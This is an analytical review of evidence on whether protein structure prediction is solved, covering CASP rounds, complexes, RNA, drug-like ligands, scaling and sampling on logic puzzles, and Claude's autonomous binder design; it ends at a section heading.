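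Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, extended the ZebraLogic puzzles to eight houses and ten attributes, which allows about 10⁴⁶ arrangements. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) solved 99 percent of the small puzzles, 6.5 percent of the extra-large ones and almost none of the new ones. They then had models translate the clues into a formal description for an exact solver, which returned the description for correction if it had no solution or more than one. With this method, gpt-oss-20b solved 94 percent of the smaller new puzzles and 71 percent of the larger ones. The solver makes no mistakes when the translation is right, so errors can accumulate only as the model translates the clues.

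The same model and solver got only 33.5 percent of the extra-large puzzles in the original set right, even though these are smaller than the puzzles in the new set. This is probably because the researchers capped answers at about 4,000 tokens for the original set and 30,000 for the new one. Plots of accuracy against size should therefore also report how many answers reached the limit at each size.

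A test case can also be new because it is larger than the training cases. The puzzle-solving network in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* was trained on snowflake sudokus of orders 4 to 6, with at most 36 cells, and then tested on larger ones. It solved 99 percent at order 7, 94 percent at order 8, 78 percent at order 9 and 50 percent at order 10, which has up to 60 cells. Testing only up to order 7 would have missed nearly all of this decline. When the network was trained on orders 6 to 8 instead, it solved 99 percent at order 10.

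### More data and larger models

More training data helps most when it resembles the cases that still fail. A version of that network that fills in the whole grid in one pass solved 89 percent of hard puzzles after training on 1,000 examples of the same sizes, and 99 percent after training on 3,957. When it was trained only on puzzles of orders 4 to 6, it solved 3 percent at order 10. Training on many more small puzzles might not have improved that result.

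Making a model larger can also help with some cases but not others. Llama-3.1-405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B and solved twice as many small ZebraLogic puzzles, but neither solved an extra-large one. Longer reasoning helped more with the extra-large puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote about ten times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-4o, solved 17 percent of them, compared with 0.5 percent for GPT-4o. If one way of adding computation doesn't improve performance on hard cases, another still might.

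Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared models of different sizes using Harmony, their measure of how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. Larger models performed more evenly across subjects in the Gemma and OLMo families, but less evenly in Qwen and Llama. When they followed two OLMo models through training, evenness dipped and then rose while average accuracy barely changed. A model's average can therefore rise while its weak subjects fall further behind, and those subjects can also catch up with little change in the average.

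In CASP16, AlphaFold 3 brought only a modest gain over AlphaFold2. For single chains, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found the same median GDT_TS for the AlphaFold 3 server and ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold2. AlphaFold 3 had a higher mean because it had fewer poor models, and it beat AlphaFold2 by more than 10 points on seven targets. Because the median was already near the experimental ceiling, only the poor models could improve much. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports a gap of about half a point between the AlphaFold 3 server and a heavily sampled AlphaFold2 on single-chain targets, but it compared them on only 12 targets, which is too few to show much.

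*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) also found that AlphaFold 3 had a slight advantage over AlphaFold 2 for complexes, but the advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 made very many attempts. By CASP's official ranking, AlphaFold 3 did better on easier targets but not on harder ones. The two systems differ in both network design and training data, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale.

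### Choosing among many attempts

CASP16 directly tested whether more attempts at each target improve predictions. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes how groups first submitted their own predictions, then received extra models, typically 8,040 per target, and could submit again. The MassiveFold team had made these models by running AlphaFold under many different settings. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the extra models did not generally bring predictions closer to the experimental structures, though they helped some of the weaker groups.

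The MassiveFold team's own analysis is more favourable. Raouraoua, Lensink and Brysbaert (2025), in *MassiveFold Data for CASP16‐CAPRI*, found that extra sampling brought the largest gains on most of the difficult interfaces between chains. They could also use the confidence scores from a routine run to predict where extra sampling would help. This analysis and the less favourable one can both be true if the pool contained better models that the groups could not pick out.

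Picking them out is hard when good attempts are rare. Suppose a fraction p of attempts are good, and a confidence score passes a share g of the good ones and a share b of the bad ones. If a user takes any attempt that passes, the chance that it is good is

pg / (pg + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the score passes 90 percent of good attempts and 10 percent of bad ones, and the user picks at random from those that pass. If 5 percent of attempts are good, the user's pick is good 32 percent of the time. If one in a thousand is good, a pool of 8,000 will almost certainly contain several, but the user's pick is good less than 1 percent of the time. Only a score that better separates good attempts from bad ones would improve these odds, because making more attempts adds good and bad ones in the same proportion.

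Lin and colleagues measured the difference between producing a right answer and picking it out, using the ZebraLogic puzzles. GPT-4o solved 31.7 percent of them on one try. With 128 tries per puzzle, it produced at least one right answer for 69.1 percent, but choosing its most common answer solved only 37.6 percent. A score of 69.1 percent is attainable on these puzzles because a program can check each answer against the clues.

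To choose among predicted protein structures, users have to rely on confidence scores, which work better for some tasks than others. For single chains in the MassiveFold pool, the model chosen by AlphaFold2's confidence typically scored about 2 lDDT points out of 100 below the best available. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* notes that the AlphaFold 3 server rose to second place when only each group's first-choice model counted, probably because it ranks its own models well. Choosing was harder for complexes. In *Massive Sampling Strategy for Antibody–Antigen Targets in CAPRI Round 55 With MassiveFold*, Raouraoua, Lensink and Brysbaert (2025) made over 6,000 predictions per target. These included acceptable or better models, but AlphaFold2's confidence score could not identify the best ones.

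For small molecules bound to proteins, *Pearl* (2025) reports that the most confident of 20 poses was not significantly better than a random one for any co-folding model it compared on Runs N' Poses. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* gives part of the reason. On average across seven models, 74.6 percent of the 25-pose sets were entirely right or entirely wrong, so even a perfect confidence score could have affected whether the chosen pose was right in only about a quarter of them.

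### Extrapolating from easy cases

Developers often plot accuracy against computation and extend the curve. A curve based on easy cases shows only how more computation affects easy cases. The table gives an invented example in which 90 percent of a benchmark's cases are easy and each tenfold increase in computation halves the errors on them. The hard cases don't improve in scenario A, but improve at the same rate as the easy ones in scenario B.

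| Computation | Errors, easy cases | Hard cases, A | Whole benchmark, A | Hard cases, B | Whole benchmark, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 60% | 13.2% | 60% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 4% | 60% | 9.6% | 30% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 2% | 60% | 7.8% | 15% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 60% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The easy cases give the same curve in both scenarios, so no amount of data on them is enough to distinguish A from B. The curve for the whole benchmark is different in the two scenarios, because in A it levels off towards 6 percent, the share of all cases that are hard and still fail. Even in A, the benchmark's errors fall by almost half, while a user with equal numbers of easy and hard cases would see errors fall only from 34 to 30.5 percent.

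Extending the curve to hard cases requires an assumption about how accuracy on easy cases relates to accuracy on hard ones. One such assumption is the one-parameter IRT model. Under it, if easy cases have a difficulty of 0 and hard ones 6, raising a method's ability from 4 to 6 raises its accuracy from 98.2 to 99.8 percent on the easy cases and from 12 to 50 percent on the hard ones. A test of 100 easy cases would probably miss the first gain. But language models can depart from this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly ahead of o1 on ZebraLogic's small and medium puzzles and 14 points behind on the extra-large ones. A developer who expects more computation to solve the hard cases should therefore test the method on them with at least two or three levels of computation and plot those results separately.

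## Judging the claim for single protein structures

AlphaFold2's results on single chains in CASP's 2020 round are the strongest evidence for calling structure prediction "solved". Its median GDT_TS was 92.4. AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that, before he saw the full distribution of scores, he worried that the median might hide some very poor predictions. Only five of the 93 predictions scored below 70.

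### Easy and hard targets

Of the round's 96 evaluation units, 58 had a usable template (27 TBM-easy and 31 TBM-hard) and 38 had at best remote relatives among known structures (15 FM/TBM and 23 FM). DeepMind reported a median of 87.0 for AlphaFold2 on the free-modelling targets, about 5 points below its overall median. Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021) assessed all 38 harder units in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*. AlphaFold2's first-choice models averaged 84.6 on these units, scoring above 70 on 33, above 80 on 29 and above 90 on 14. The best first-choice models from all other groups combined averaged 66.5.

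The high average was therefore not mainly due to easy targets. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) give a mean of 88.0 for AlphaFold2's first-choice models on 92 units. If the 38 harder units averaged 84.6, the other 54 must have averaged about 90.4. Someone with only hard targets could expect a mean about 3 points below the published one. But in earlier rounds, accuracy was much lower on difficult targets, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

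The 2020 gap is wider with a stricter threshold. AlphaFold2 scored above 90 on 37 percent of the harder units and on roughly 80 percent of the others. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the harder targets tended to have poorer experimental data, because well-studied protein families often give better crystals. They could not tell how much of the difference came from the predictions and how much from the measurements.

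AlQuraishi also considered whether the 2020 targets had been easy. Kryshtafovych (2020) told the conference that they were harder than in previous rounds. AlQuraishi adds that CASP's free-modelling targets are harder than most structures that laboratories deposit in the PDB. Robin and colleagues' count supports him, because more than half of the PDB's 2020 releases had a close relative in the archive. CASP's scores therefore slightly understate how well AlphaFold2 works for a biologist whose proteins resemble typical PDB entries.

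AlphaFold2 can't have copied its answers from known structures either. For each of the 38 harder units, Kinch and colleagues used the measured structure to search for the most similar known one. Even with that advantage, the best match rarely scored above 50 on a similarity scale from 0 to 100, and AlphaFold2's model was closer to the target every time. For one chain of 404 residues, the best match scored 15.3 and AlphaFold2's model scored 92.7.

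Ten of the 38 were new folds. AlphaFold2 scored below 70 on only five of the 38, and at least one of those five had a known relative, so it reached 70 on at least six of the ten new folds. The sample is small, though, and the 95 percent Wilson interval for the overall success rate (33 of 38) runs from 73 to 94 percent.

### The five low scores

AlQuraishi reports that two of the five low-scoring predictions were for structures measured by NMR and the other three were for chains from complexes. All five seem to have been among the 38 harder units, since Kinch and colleagues also count five predictions scoring below 70 in that group.

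NMR measures proteins in solution, and researchers infer the structure from indirect evidence, such as which atoms are close together. Another team reanalysed the original data for T1029, one of the two NMR targets, and found that AlphaFold2's model fitted them better than the laboratory's structure did. Jumper and colleagues report that the model scored 89 against the team's recalculated structure. The team had used the model to guide the recalculation, which would tend to raise the score, but the better fit to the original data is separate evidence that the laboratory's structure was at fault. The other NMR target is a flexible protein, and the model may match one of its less common shapes.

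For the chains from complexes, Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that such mismatches are in one sense not computational failures, because CASP had not told the predictors how the chains fit together. One of these chains comes from a bacterial flagellum, where dozens of copies form a ring and each copy exchanges a loop with its neighbour. AlphaFold2 scored 50.5 on it. When Kinch and colleagues compared AlphaFold2's model with a version of the target in which the loop had not been exchanged, the score rose only to 59.7, so the exchange explains only part of the error. Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold2 also put a long sheet at the wrong angle and curled it incorrectly.

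### How much people helped

DeepMind entered CASP's "human" category, which allows predictors to intervene, and its researchers intervened on a few targets. Their work on three of them raised the average score by 1.14 points. Most of that gain came from an enzyme of about 2,200 residues from a virus that infects bacteria. CASP had released it as nine separate pieces. The automatic system scored 16.6 on one piece and 44.0 on another. The researchers found many more related sequences by searching with the whole enzyme, then gave the system its own predictions of some pieces as templates. The submitted models of those two pieces scored 83.3 and 87.7.

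DeepMind then retrained the system on longer stretches of protein. When it reran every target automatically, the average score was within 0.01 points of the average for its submitted predictions. The rerun was not a fair test, because the developers had changed the system in response to difficulties with these targets. Later rounds are better evidence that people are not needed. In their overview of the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that an automatic server, Yang-Server, had the highest backbone scores for single chains of any individual group.

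### Later rounds

After AlphaFold2, scores for single chains had little room to rise. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a small improvement from 2020 to 2022 and almost none from 2022 to 2024, despite the release of AlphaFold 3, although the number of poor scores continued to fall. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, who assessed the 2024 round, told the conference that the single-protein "folding problem" was still "solved", because nobody had predicted a fold incorrectly (*Analysis and evaluation of CASP16 protein monomer predictions*).

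That statement refers to the best model that any group submitted for each target. Their published paper, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, shows that most groups did badly on some targets and that very few got one particular target right. A biologist who ran one program on that target would probably have got a wrong structure. The 2024 results show that the field as a whole could find every fold, which is a weaker claim than saying that a single method could.

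The 2026 CASP round has so far produced rankings but little evidence on whether accuracy has improved. Mao and Yang report that a team led by Nankai University ranked first for single chains, both overall and for whole-structure accuracy. Its software, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and chooses among their models. In the same round, CASP dropped single proteins from its test of how well groups estimate the accuracy of other people's models.

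### Estimating the experimental ceiling

The organisers attribute the plateau to experimental error. Based on several kinds of comparison, they argue that predictions for most proteins already agree with experiments about as closely as that error allows.

The simplest is to compare two measurements of the same protein, which score about 90 against each other if they come from different crystal forms. Suppose two measurements differ by an RMSD of 0.8 ångströms and their errors are independent and equally large. Squared errors add, so each measurement has an error of

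0.8 / √2 = 0.57 ångströms

A prediction that is also 0.8 ångströms from one of the measurements would then be as accurate as the other measurement. Agreement between two experiments is therefore a good standard for "as accurate as an experiment". But a prediction can do better than that, because a perfect one would be only 0.57 ångströms from the measurement.

The organisers also arrived at 90 from earlier results. For each round, they plotted the best score on each target against the target's difficulty and drew a trend line. The lines for earlier rounds reached about 90 for the easiest targets, but they depended on how good the older methods were as well as on experimental error. The line for AlphaFold2's round started at about 95, so 90 was evidently not the maximum.

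Another approach is to look at where good predictions still differ from experiments. In 2020, predictions matched experiments less closely for targets with low-resolution experimental data. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, examined 105 residues from seven targets whose best models were wrong only in small regions. He found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their usual positions. This would be stronger evidence if he had also reported how often correctly predicted surface residues were that close to a neighbour.

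Some disagreements between predictions and experimental structures come from experimenters' mistakes. In 2020, a prediction helped a laboratory correct an error in how it had fitted the sequence to its data, and in 2024 an assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to three cryo-EM structures. John Moult said in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that in other cases it was unclear whether the prediction or the experiment was wrong.

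The plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling, because most of the leading groups in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold. A weakness shared by their methods could make their scores level off at the same point. GDT_TS also has a limit unrelated to experimental error. Its smallest distance cutoff is 1 ångström, so a model with every residue 0.9 ångströms out of place scores 100.

In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental maps of where the electrons are in protein crystals. A published structure is someone's interpretation of such a map, so the team used the maps directly to avoid treating that interpretation as the correct answer. Many predictions fitted the maps very closely. But some with high confidence scores did not, because the whole chain was distorted, the domains were at the wrong angle, or parts of the backbone and side chains were in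 the wrong places. The team recommended using predictions as hypotheses and checking important details by experiment.

Errors in interpreting the maps can't explain those mismatches, although the crystal may have changed the protein's shape. The organisers' argument is therefore plausible for the backbones of most proteins, as measured by GDT_TS, but it doesn't show that predictions are as accurate as good experiments in every detail.

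### Proteins that never become targets

CASP can only test predictions of structures that a laboratory has measured. The laboratory has to produce enough of the protein, purify it, and either crystallize it or get clear images of it with an electron microscope. Proteins that fail at any of these steps never become targets. Even when the measurement succeeds, flexible parts of the chain may be missing from the structure, and CASP doesn't score them.

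Many of those missing parts are disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Some take on a shape when they bind another molecule, and others stay flexible while they work. No single set of coordinates correctly describes such a region, so the most a program like AlphaFold2 can usefully do is indicate that the region is disordered.

These regions matter much more in a whole organism's proteins than in CASP. In 2021, Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues at DeepMind ran AlphaFold2 on 98.5 percent of human proteins. For each residue, AlphaFold2 gives a score called pLDDT, its own estimate, from 0 to 100, of how accurately it has placed the residue's surroundings. About 58 percent of human residues scored above 70, which counts as confident, and 36 percent scored above 90, which counts as very confident. These results were a large gain over experimental structures, which covered only 17 percent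 of residues at the time, but they were much weaker than the results at CASP, where almost every prediction was good.

Much of the remaining 42 percent is probably disordered, and Jumper and colleagues note that a low pLDDT can indicate real disorder. How well AlphaFold2 did on residues that have a structure to predict depends on how many residues are disordered. Suppose the disordered residues all get low scores. If 40 percent of human residues are disordered, AlphaFold2 made confident predictions for 58 of the other 60 percent, or 97 percent of the structured residues. If only 20 percent are disordered, it did so for 58 of the other 80, or 73 percent. Treating these percentages as success rates assumes that every confident prediction is correct, which is not quite true.

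The number of available predictions can't show whether the problem is solved. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million, but it includes a protein whether AlphaFold's confidence was high for most of the chain or very little of it.

### Weak spots

The targets that most groups got wrong in 2024 show where the programs still fail on proteins that do have a structure. The clearest case comes from a virus that makes one long chain and then cuts it into separate proteins. A laboratory had measured the structure of a piece of this chain that included most of one protein but only part of another. Most groups predicted that the end of the piece would be an extended helix, as it probably is in the full-length protein. In the measured structure, the end folds back and joins a sheet. Four of the five models from the Wallner group, which generates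 very large numbers of models, resembled the measured structure. Research on related viruses has since confirmed that truncating the chain this way causes a large change in shape.

The programs are also largely insensitive to mutations, but this barely affects CASP's scores because most targets are close to natural sequences. Yuan and colleagues suggest that future rounds focus on mutated and truncated proteins.

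Binding partners cause errors even when the overall fold is right. One target in 2024 was part of a complex that bacteria use for defence. Most groups predicted its core correctly but got the direction of a loop wrong, because the loop takes its shape from a neighbouring protein. Among models that scored above 80 overall, residues that touch another chain or unit were also predicted less accurately than the rest.

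A prediction can be correct even when a molecule that binds to the protein is missing from the input. In 2020, AlphaFold2 correctly modelled the places where three targets bind zinc or haem (the iron-containing group that carries oxygen in blood), although its input included neither. It was less successful with a transporter that switches between facing into the cell and facing out of it. In the experiment, a large molecule held the protein in its outward-facing shape. AlphaFold2's top-ranked model faced inward, and its third faced outward. Later experiments suggested that the inward-facing model was right for the transporter's other state. A program needs information about the conditions as well as the sequence to predict the structures of proteins like this one, or of the rarer ones that switch folds completely.

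The programs also tend to predict structures that are too regular. Two small units in 2024 contained slightly bent helices, but most groups predicted longer, straight ones. A related target lacked the bends, so the sequence alignment may have led to the wrong shape.

It is less clear how much having few known relatives reduces the accuracy of a protein's predicted structure. AlphaFold2's accuracy on the hardest targets of 2020 did not depend on the number of related sequences. In a much larger test, DeepMind found that accuracy fell when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, although many of those predictions were still good. The 2024 assessors found better results for targets with more relatives, but the organisers considered the effect minor. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, advise caution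 with truly novel proteins, because the success in 2024 was mainly on targets with at least a distant relative among known structures. AlphaFold2 did predict most of the ten new folds in 2020 well, but ten is too few to be sure of the same for every new family.

### A bounded verdict

The evidence supports calling one fairly large problem solved: predicting the backbone of natural protein chains that hold a stable shape on their own and have at least a few dozen known relatives. Current programs do this accurately, meaning with a GDT_TS above 70, about nine times out of ten. AlphaFold2 reached that score on 87 of 92 units in 2020, or 95 percent (95 percent interval, 88 to 98 percent), when Jumper and colleagues counted the best of its five models. The success rate was nearly as high for targets without a usable template. Accuracy is lower for very large proteins. Users should check the confidence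 scores, which are usually a good guide but are sometimes high for parts that are wrong.

The claim does not cover disordered regions, the effects of mutations and truncations, or shapes that depend on a binding partner. It also does not imply that predicted side chains are accurate enough for drug design.

Someone who calls the problem solved without qualification would say that these exceptions are different problems. A program that receives one sequence can't determine what the protein will bind to, and a disordered region has no single structure to predict. On the original question of how a chain's sequence determines its fold, at least one group succeeded on each target in 2024, and for many proteins the remaining differences between prediction and experiment are no larger than those between two experiments.

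A critic would reply that people narrowed the question after seeing the results. AlQuraishi's December 2020 claim excludes chains that need a partner, and he already knew when he wrote it that three of the five low scores came from complexes. The critic would add that many proteins function by binding, moving and changing shape, and that a program can predict a structure without explaining why the protein folds that way.

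The objection that the 2020 claim narrowed the question has some merit, but less now, because the field has since passed two more blind rounds on new targets. The programs also had no information about the partners, which is a reason for the exclusion that does not depend on the scores. The critic's point about biology is a good reason to state the claim's limits every time it is made. A researcher can usually rely on a prediction for the fold of an ordinary bacterial enzyme, but still needs an experiment to learn how a mutation disables that enzyme.

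## Judging the claim for complexes, RNA, drug-like molecules and designed proteins

The claim that structure prediction is solved for single protein chains leaves out other problems, most of which involve a second molecule or a second shape. CASP has scored complexes of several protein chains as a separate category since 2014. In 2022 it added RNA, small molecules bound to proteins, and molecules that take more than one shape. Calling prediction solved is much harder to defend in all of these areas, though more so in some than in others.

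### Complexes of several chains

Two chains can each be folded perfectly in a model and still be joined in the wrong place, so assessors look mainly at the interface, where the chains touch. CASP's interface contact score (ICS) compares the pairs of residues in contact across the interface in the model with those in the measured structure. If P is the share of the model's contacts that are real, and R is the share of the real contacts that the model includes, then

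ICS = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model has 50 contacts, of which 40 are real, and the measured interface has 80. Then precision (P) is 0.8, recall (R) is 0.5, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.62. A model that places the partner on the wrong side of the protein scores zero.

Scores for complexes rose sharply between CASP14 in 2020 and CASP15 in 2022, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute to deep-learning methods based on AlphaFold. In CASP16, in 2024, the mean and median scores over 40 complexes were both around 0.8. These were a little higher than in 2022, but the assessors think slightly easier targets may explain part of the rise. Nobody has measured the experimental ceiling for this score. The organisers believe it is above 0.8, so they do not think predictions of complexes have reached experimental accuracy.

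The 0.8 figure apparently uses the best model from any group for each target, and it averages very different results. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30 percent of the targets were very hard, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Even a group that got all the other complexes right would have succeeded on at most 77.5 percent of targets (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25). The assessors call predicting complexes "an unsolved challenge".

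Many of the hardest targets were antibodies bound to their antigens, the molecules they recognise. When two proteins have evolved together for a long time, predictors can use correlated mutations to find the contacts between them, as they do within a single chain. But an animal makes a new antibody within weeks, so the antibody and its antigen have no shared evolutionary history. Success on complexes whose proteins evolved together is therefore poor evidence that a predictor will succeed on antibodies.

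One group, kozakovvajda, succeeded on over 60 percent of the antibody targets, far more than any other. The organisers count eight such targets, and the group scored poorly on three. Five successes out of eight give a 95 percent Wilson interval of 31 to 86 percent for its success rate. The group generated starting positions with a traditional physics-based docking program, then sampled and refined them with several versions of AlphaFold. The organisers can't tell how much of the success came from the physics.

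Most published scores for complexes also come from tests in which the predictor knows the stoichiometry, which is the number of copies of each chain. Biologists often don't know it. CASP used to supply this information, but in 2024 it was withheld at first. Many groups worked out the right numbers for about 70 percent of the targets, usually from related complexes. They had more trouble with large assemblies and with targets unlike the available templates. A model with the wrong number of chains can't be fully correct, so a biologist who has only the sequences can expect a lower success rate than the published scores imply.

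### RNA

Many RNA molecules, which are chains of nucleotides, fold into definite shapes as proteins do. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets. When no related structure could serve as a template, almost every predicted structure was poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. The best group, Vfold, combined deep learning with older methods and beat the AlphaFold 3 server, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no overall improvement since the 2022 round.

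An average can mislead even within one RNA molecule. Stretches of the chain form double helices through Watson-Crick pairs, the standard pairings between nucleotides, and predictors got most of these pairs right. They usually missed the non-canonical pairs, which help hold the helices in place. For one target, the closest model had only two discrepancies among its Watson-Crick pairs, but it contained none of the six non-canonical pairs in the measured structure and added one that isn't there. A score over all the pairs would still look respectable because most of them are Watson-Crick pairs.

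The organisers think the main cause is a shortage of training data, though the different interactions in RNA may also make the problem harder. In 2024 the PDB released 116 RNA-only structures. At that rate, collecting another 10,000 would take 86 years.

Some people still claimed that deep learning had solved the structures of nucleic acids (RNA and DNA). CASP (2026) responds to these claims with the results of CASP16 and of a later contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In both, deep learning was usually no better than classical methods, and both approaches failed badly when no related structures were available.

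### Drug-like molecules

For small molecules, CASP16 obtained unpublished structures from the drug companies Roche and Idorsia. Of the 228 complexes, 189 (83 percent) were of the enzyme autotaxin, 20 of a coronavirus enzyme called Mpro, 17 of chymase and two of cathepsin G. If every complex counts equally, a program's average mostly measures how well it handles autotaxin.

The organisers call this set relatively easy. All four proteins are well-known drug targets, and the companies' chemists were refining compounds, which usually means making variants of a molecule already known to bind. The PDB already held structures of the same proteins with other ligands and, for many of the new molecules, structures with fragments of them in place. A co-folding model could have learned from all of these structures.

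The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 and AutoDock Vina, a popular traditional docking program, as controls. AlphaFold 3 beat every group that took part. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, but some bad failures pulled the mean up to nearly 2. Computational chemists usually count a pose within 2.5 ångströms as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy a chemist choosing the next compound to make, and suggest a threshold of 1 ångström. About half of AlphaFold 3's poses met that standard.

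Vina did much worse, mainly because of poor results on one of the four data sets. These results are good evidence that deep learning helps when chemists are refining compounds for a familiar protein, but weaker evidence that it helps with new drug targets, where there is less data to learn from. Runs N' Poses found that co-folding models lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar complexes. One group in CASP16 accurately predicted the compound's pose for a target where researchers were looking for a new class of compound, which is encouraging, but CASP16 included only one such target.

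Predictions of affinity, the strength of binding, were much worse. The organisers measured these with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of molecules ranked in the right order of affinity minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The reported value was 0.42, so, ignoring ties, predictors ordered 71 percent of pairs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

CASP then gave the predictors the measured structures and let them try again, but the results did not improve, so wrong poses can't have been the main obstacle. A program that placed every molecule perfectly might still be unable to identify which one binds best, which is what a chemist most wants to know.

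### Molecules with several shapes

Ten CASP16 targets had two or more distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and all five had partial templates. Only one of the five had an accurate model of a previously unknown shape. That target was a porin, a barrel-shaped protein whose strands bend inward to touch a ligand, and the PDB already contained distant relatives in that state.

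A low score is harder to interpret here than for a single structure. Laboratories may have observed only some of a molecule's shapes, so a prediction that matches none of them could still be right. The predictions are probably somewhat better than the scores indicate, but nobody knows by how much.

A different test avoided this problem by having predictors submit the whole range of positions taken by a flexible six-residue linker between two domains. They could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with the share of time the linker spends in each. CASP compared the predictions for two versions of the linker with two kinds of experimental data, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both. The 2022 round had been a little more hopeful because several groups predicted an unseen rearrangement caused by a single mutation, so current methods sometimes respond to mutations.

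### A round built around known failures

The CASP organisers saw signs of a plateau in the 2024 results and designed CASP17, in 2026, around the areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded. They created a separate category for immune complexes, covering antibodies, nanobodies (small antibody fragments from animals such as llamas) and T-cell receptors. They wanted these targets to be unrelated to one another, which makes each result more informative. They also sought RNA and DNA targets without related structures, and a wider range of realistic conditions for small molecules.

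They also kept single proteins and ordinary complexes, but concentrated on difficult ones: membrane proteins, proteins with few informative relatives, and anything with more than 1,000 amino acids. The few membrane proteins in recent rounds were no harder to predict than other proteins, so not all of these categories are proven weaknesses.

When a round's targets are harder, its scores can't be compared directly with those of earlier rounds. Suppose a method gets 90 percent of ordinary complexes and 25 percent of hard ones right. If 30 percent of the targets are hard, it scores 70.5 percent. Two years later, it gets 40 percent of the hard ones right and still gets 90 percent of the ordinary ones, but 80 percent of the targets are now hard. Its score falls to 50 percent even though the method has improved.

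CASP plans to apply its earlier scoring criteria where it can, which would show the effect of a change in scoring but not of a change in targets. To measure the effect of the new targets, someone has to run the 2024 programs, unchanged, on the 2026 targets. Running new programs on the 2024 targets would not be a reliable test because those structures are now public and may be in the training data. MassiveFold again supplied large sets of AlphaFold-based models for complexes, which could serve as the control if the team made them the same way as before.

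CASP scheduled its assessments for release on 29 November, the day before its conference was due to open in Rome. Mao and Yang report that the team led by Nankai University ranked first for immune complexes, for complexes overall and for predicting stoichiometry. Among automatic servers, it also ranked first for complexes of proteins with nucleic acids. Ranking first for immune complexes doesn't show that antibody prediction is solved, because rankings don't measure how often a team was right. Vfold, for example, ranked first for RNA in 2024 even though most models without a template were poor.

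### Designing proteins that bind

Protein design reverses the prediction problem. The designer starts with one protein, called the target, and must invent another that sticks to it, called a binder. "Target" has this meaning in the rest of this discussion of design. Many different binders may work, and a laboratory can test them, so it is fair to submit 30 designs and count the project a success if one works.

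In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders for 14 of 15 targets. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes the experiment. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, received a prompt of about 16,000 words on how to run a design project. They had 24 to 48 hours and a budget for computing. Without further scientific help, they chose where on each target to bind, installed public design programs, generated candidates and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured binding. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or 27 percent. (A sixteenth target clumped together and gave no usable data.)

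The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of targets. Three of them, TREM2, VEGF-A and IL-7Rα, produced 175 of the 354 binders from 270 designs, a rate of 65 percent. The rate for the other 12 was 17 percent. None of 90 designs bound MBP, a bacterial protein, and only three of 90 bound BBF-14, an artificial protein with no evolutionary history. Shanehsazzadeh describes the results for two of the 14 successful targets as marginal.

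Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) explains that the company mostly chose targets common in design benchmarks so that it could compare its results with published ones. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two testing laboratories, had run open competitions on six of the targets. The table compares Claude's designs with competition entries of a similar type.

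| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

These competitions also show that the targets differ widely in difficulty. TREM2 was easy for the other entrants too, and nine of the ten designs from a separate automated project had bound it. For 15-PGDH, only one entry in 106 had worked. Adaptyv writes that Claude surpassed the hit rates of all Adaptyv's competitions, but the differences for EGFR and 15-PGDH are small enough to be due to chance.

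Claude also had access to the results of four of the competitions (TREM2, RBX1, Nipah G and EGFR) in the reading list that came with the prompt. Anthropic included 15-PGDH and GDF-8 partly because Claude could not draw on recorded successes for them. For those two targets, 15 of 90 designs bound (17 percent), compared with 28 percent for the others. But two targets are too few to show that prior results caused the difference.

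Shanehsazzadeh compared the tested sequences with every protein chain in the PDB, and 98 percent had no match of 30 percent identity or more, so the designs were not copies. The binding sites were less original, because for eight of the ten targets with a known natural partner, at least 91 percent of the designs were meant to bind where that partner binds.

### Whether Claude solved binder design

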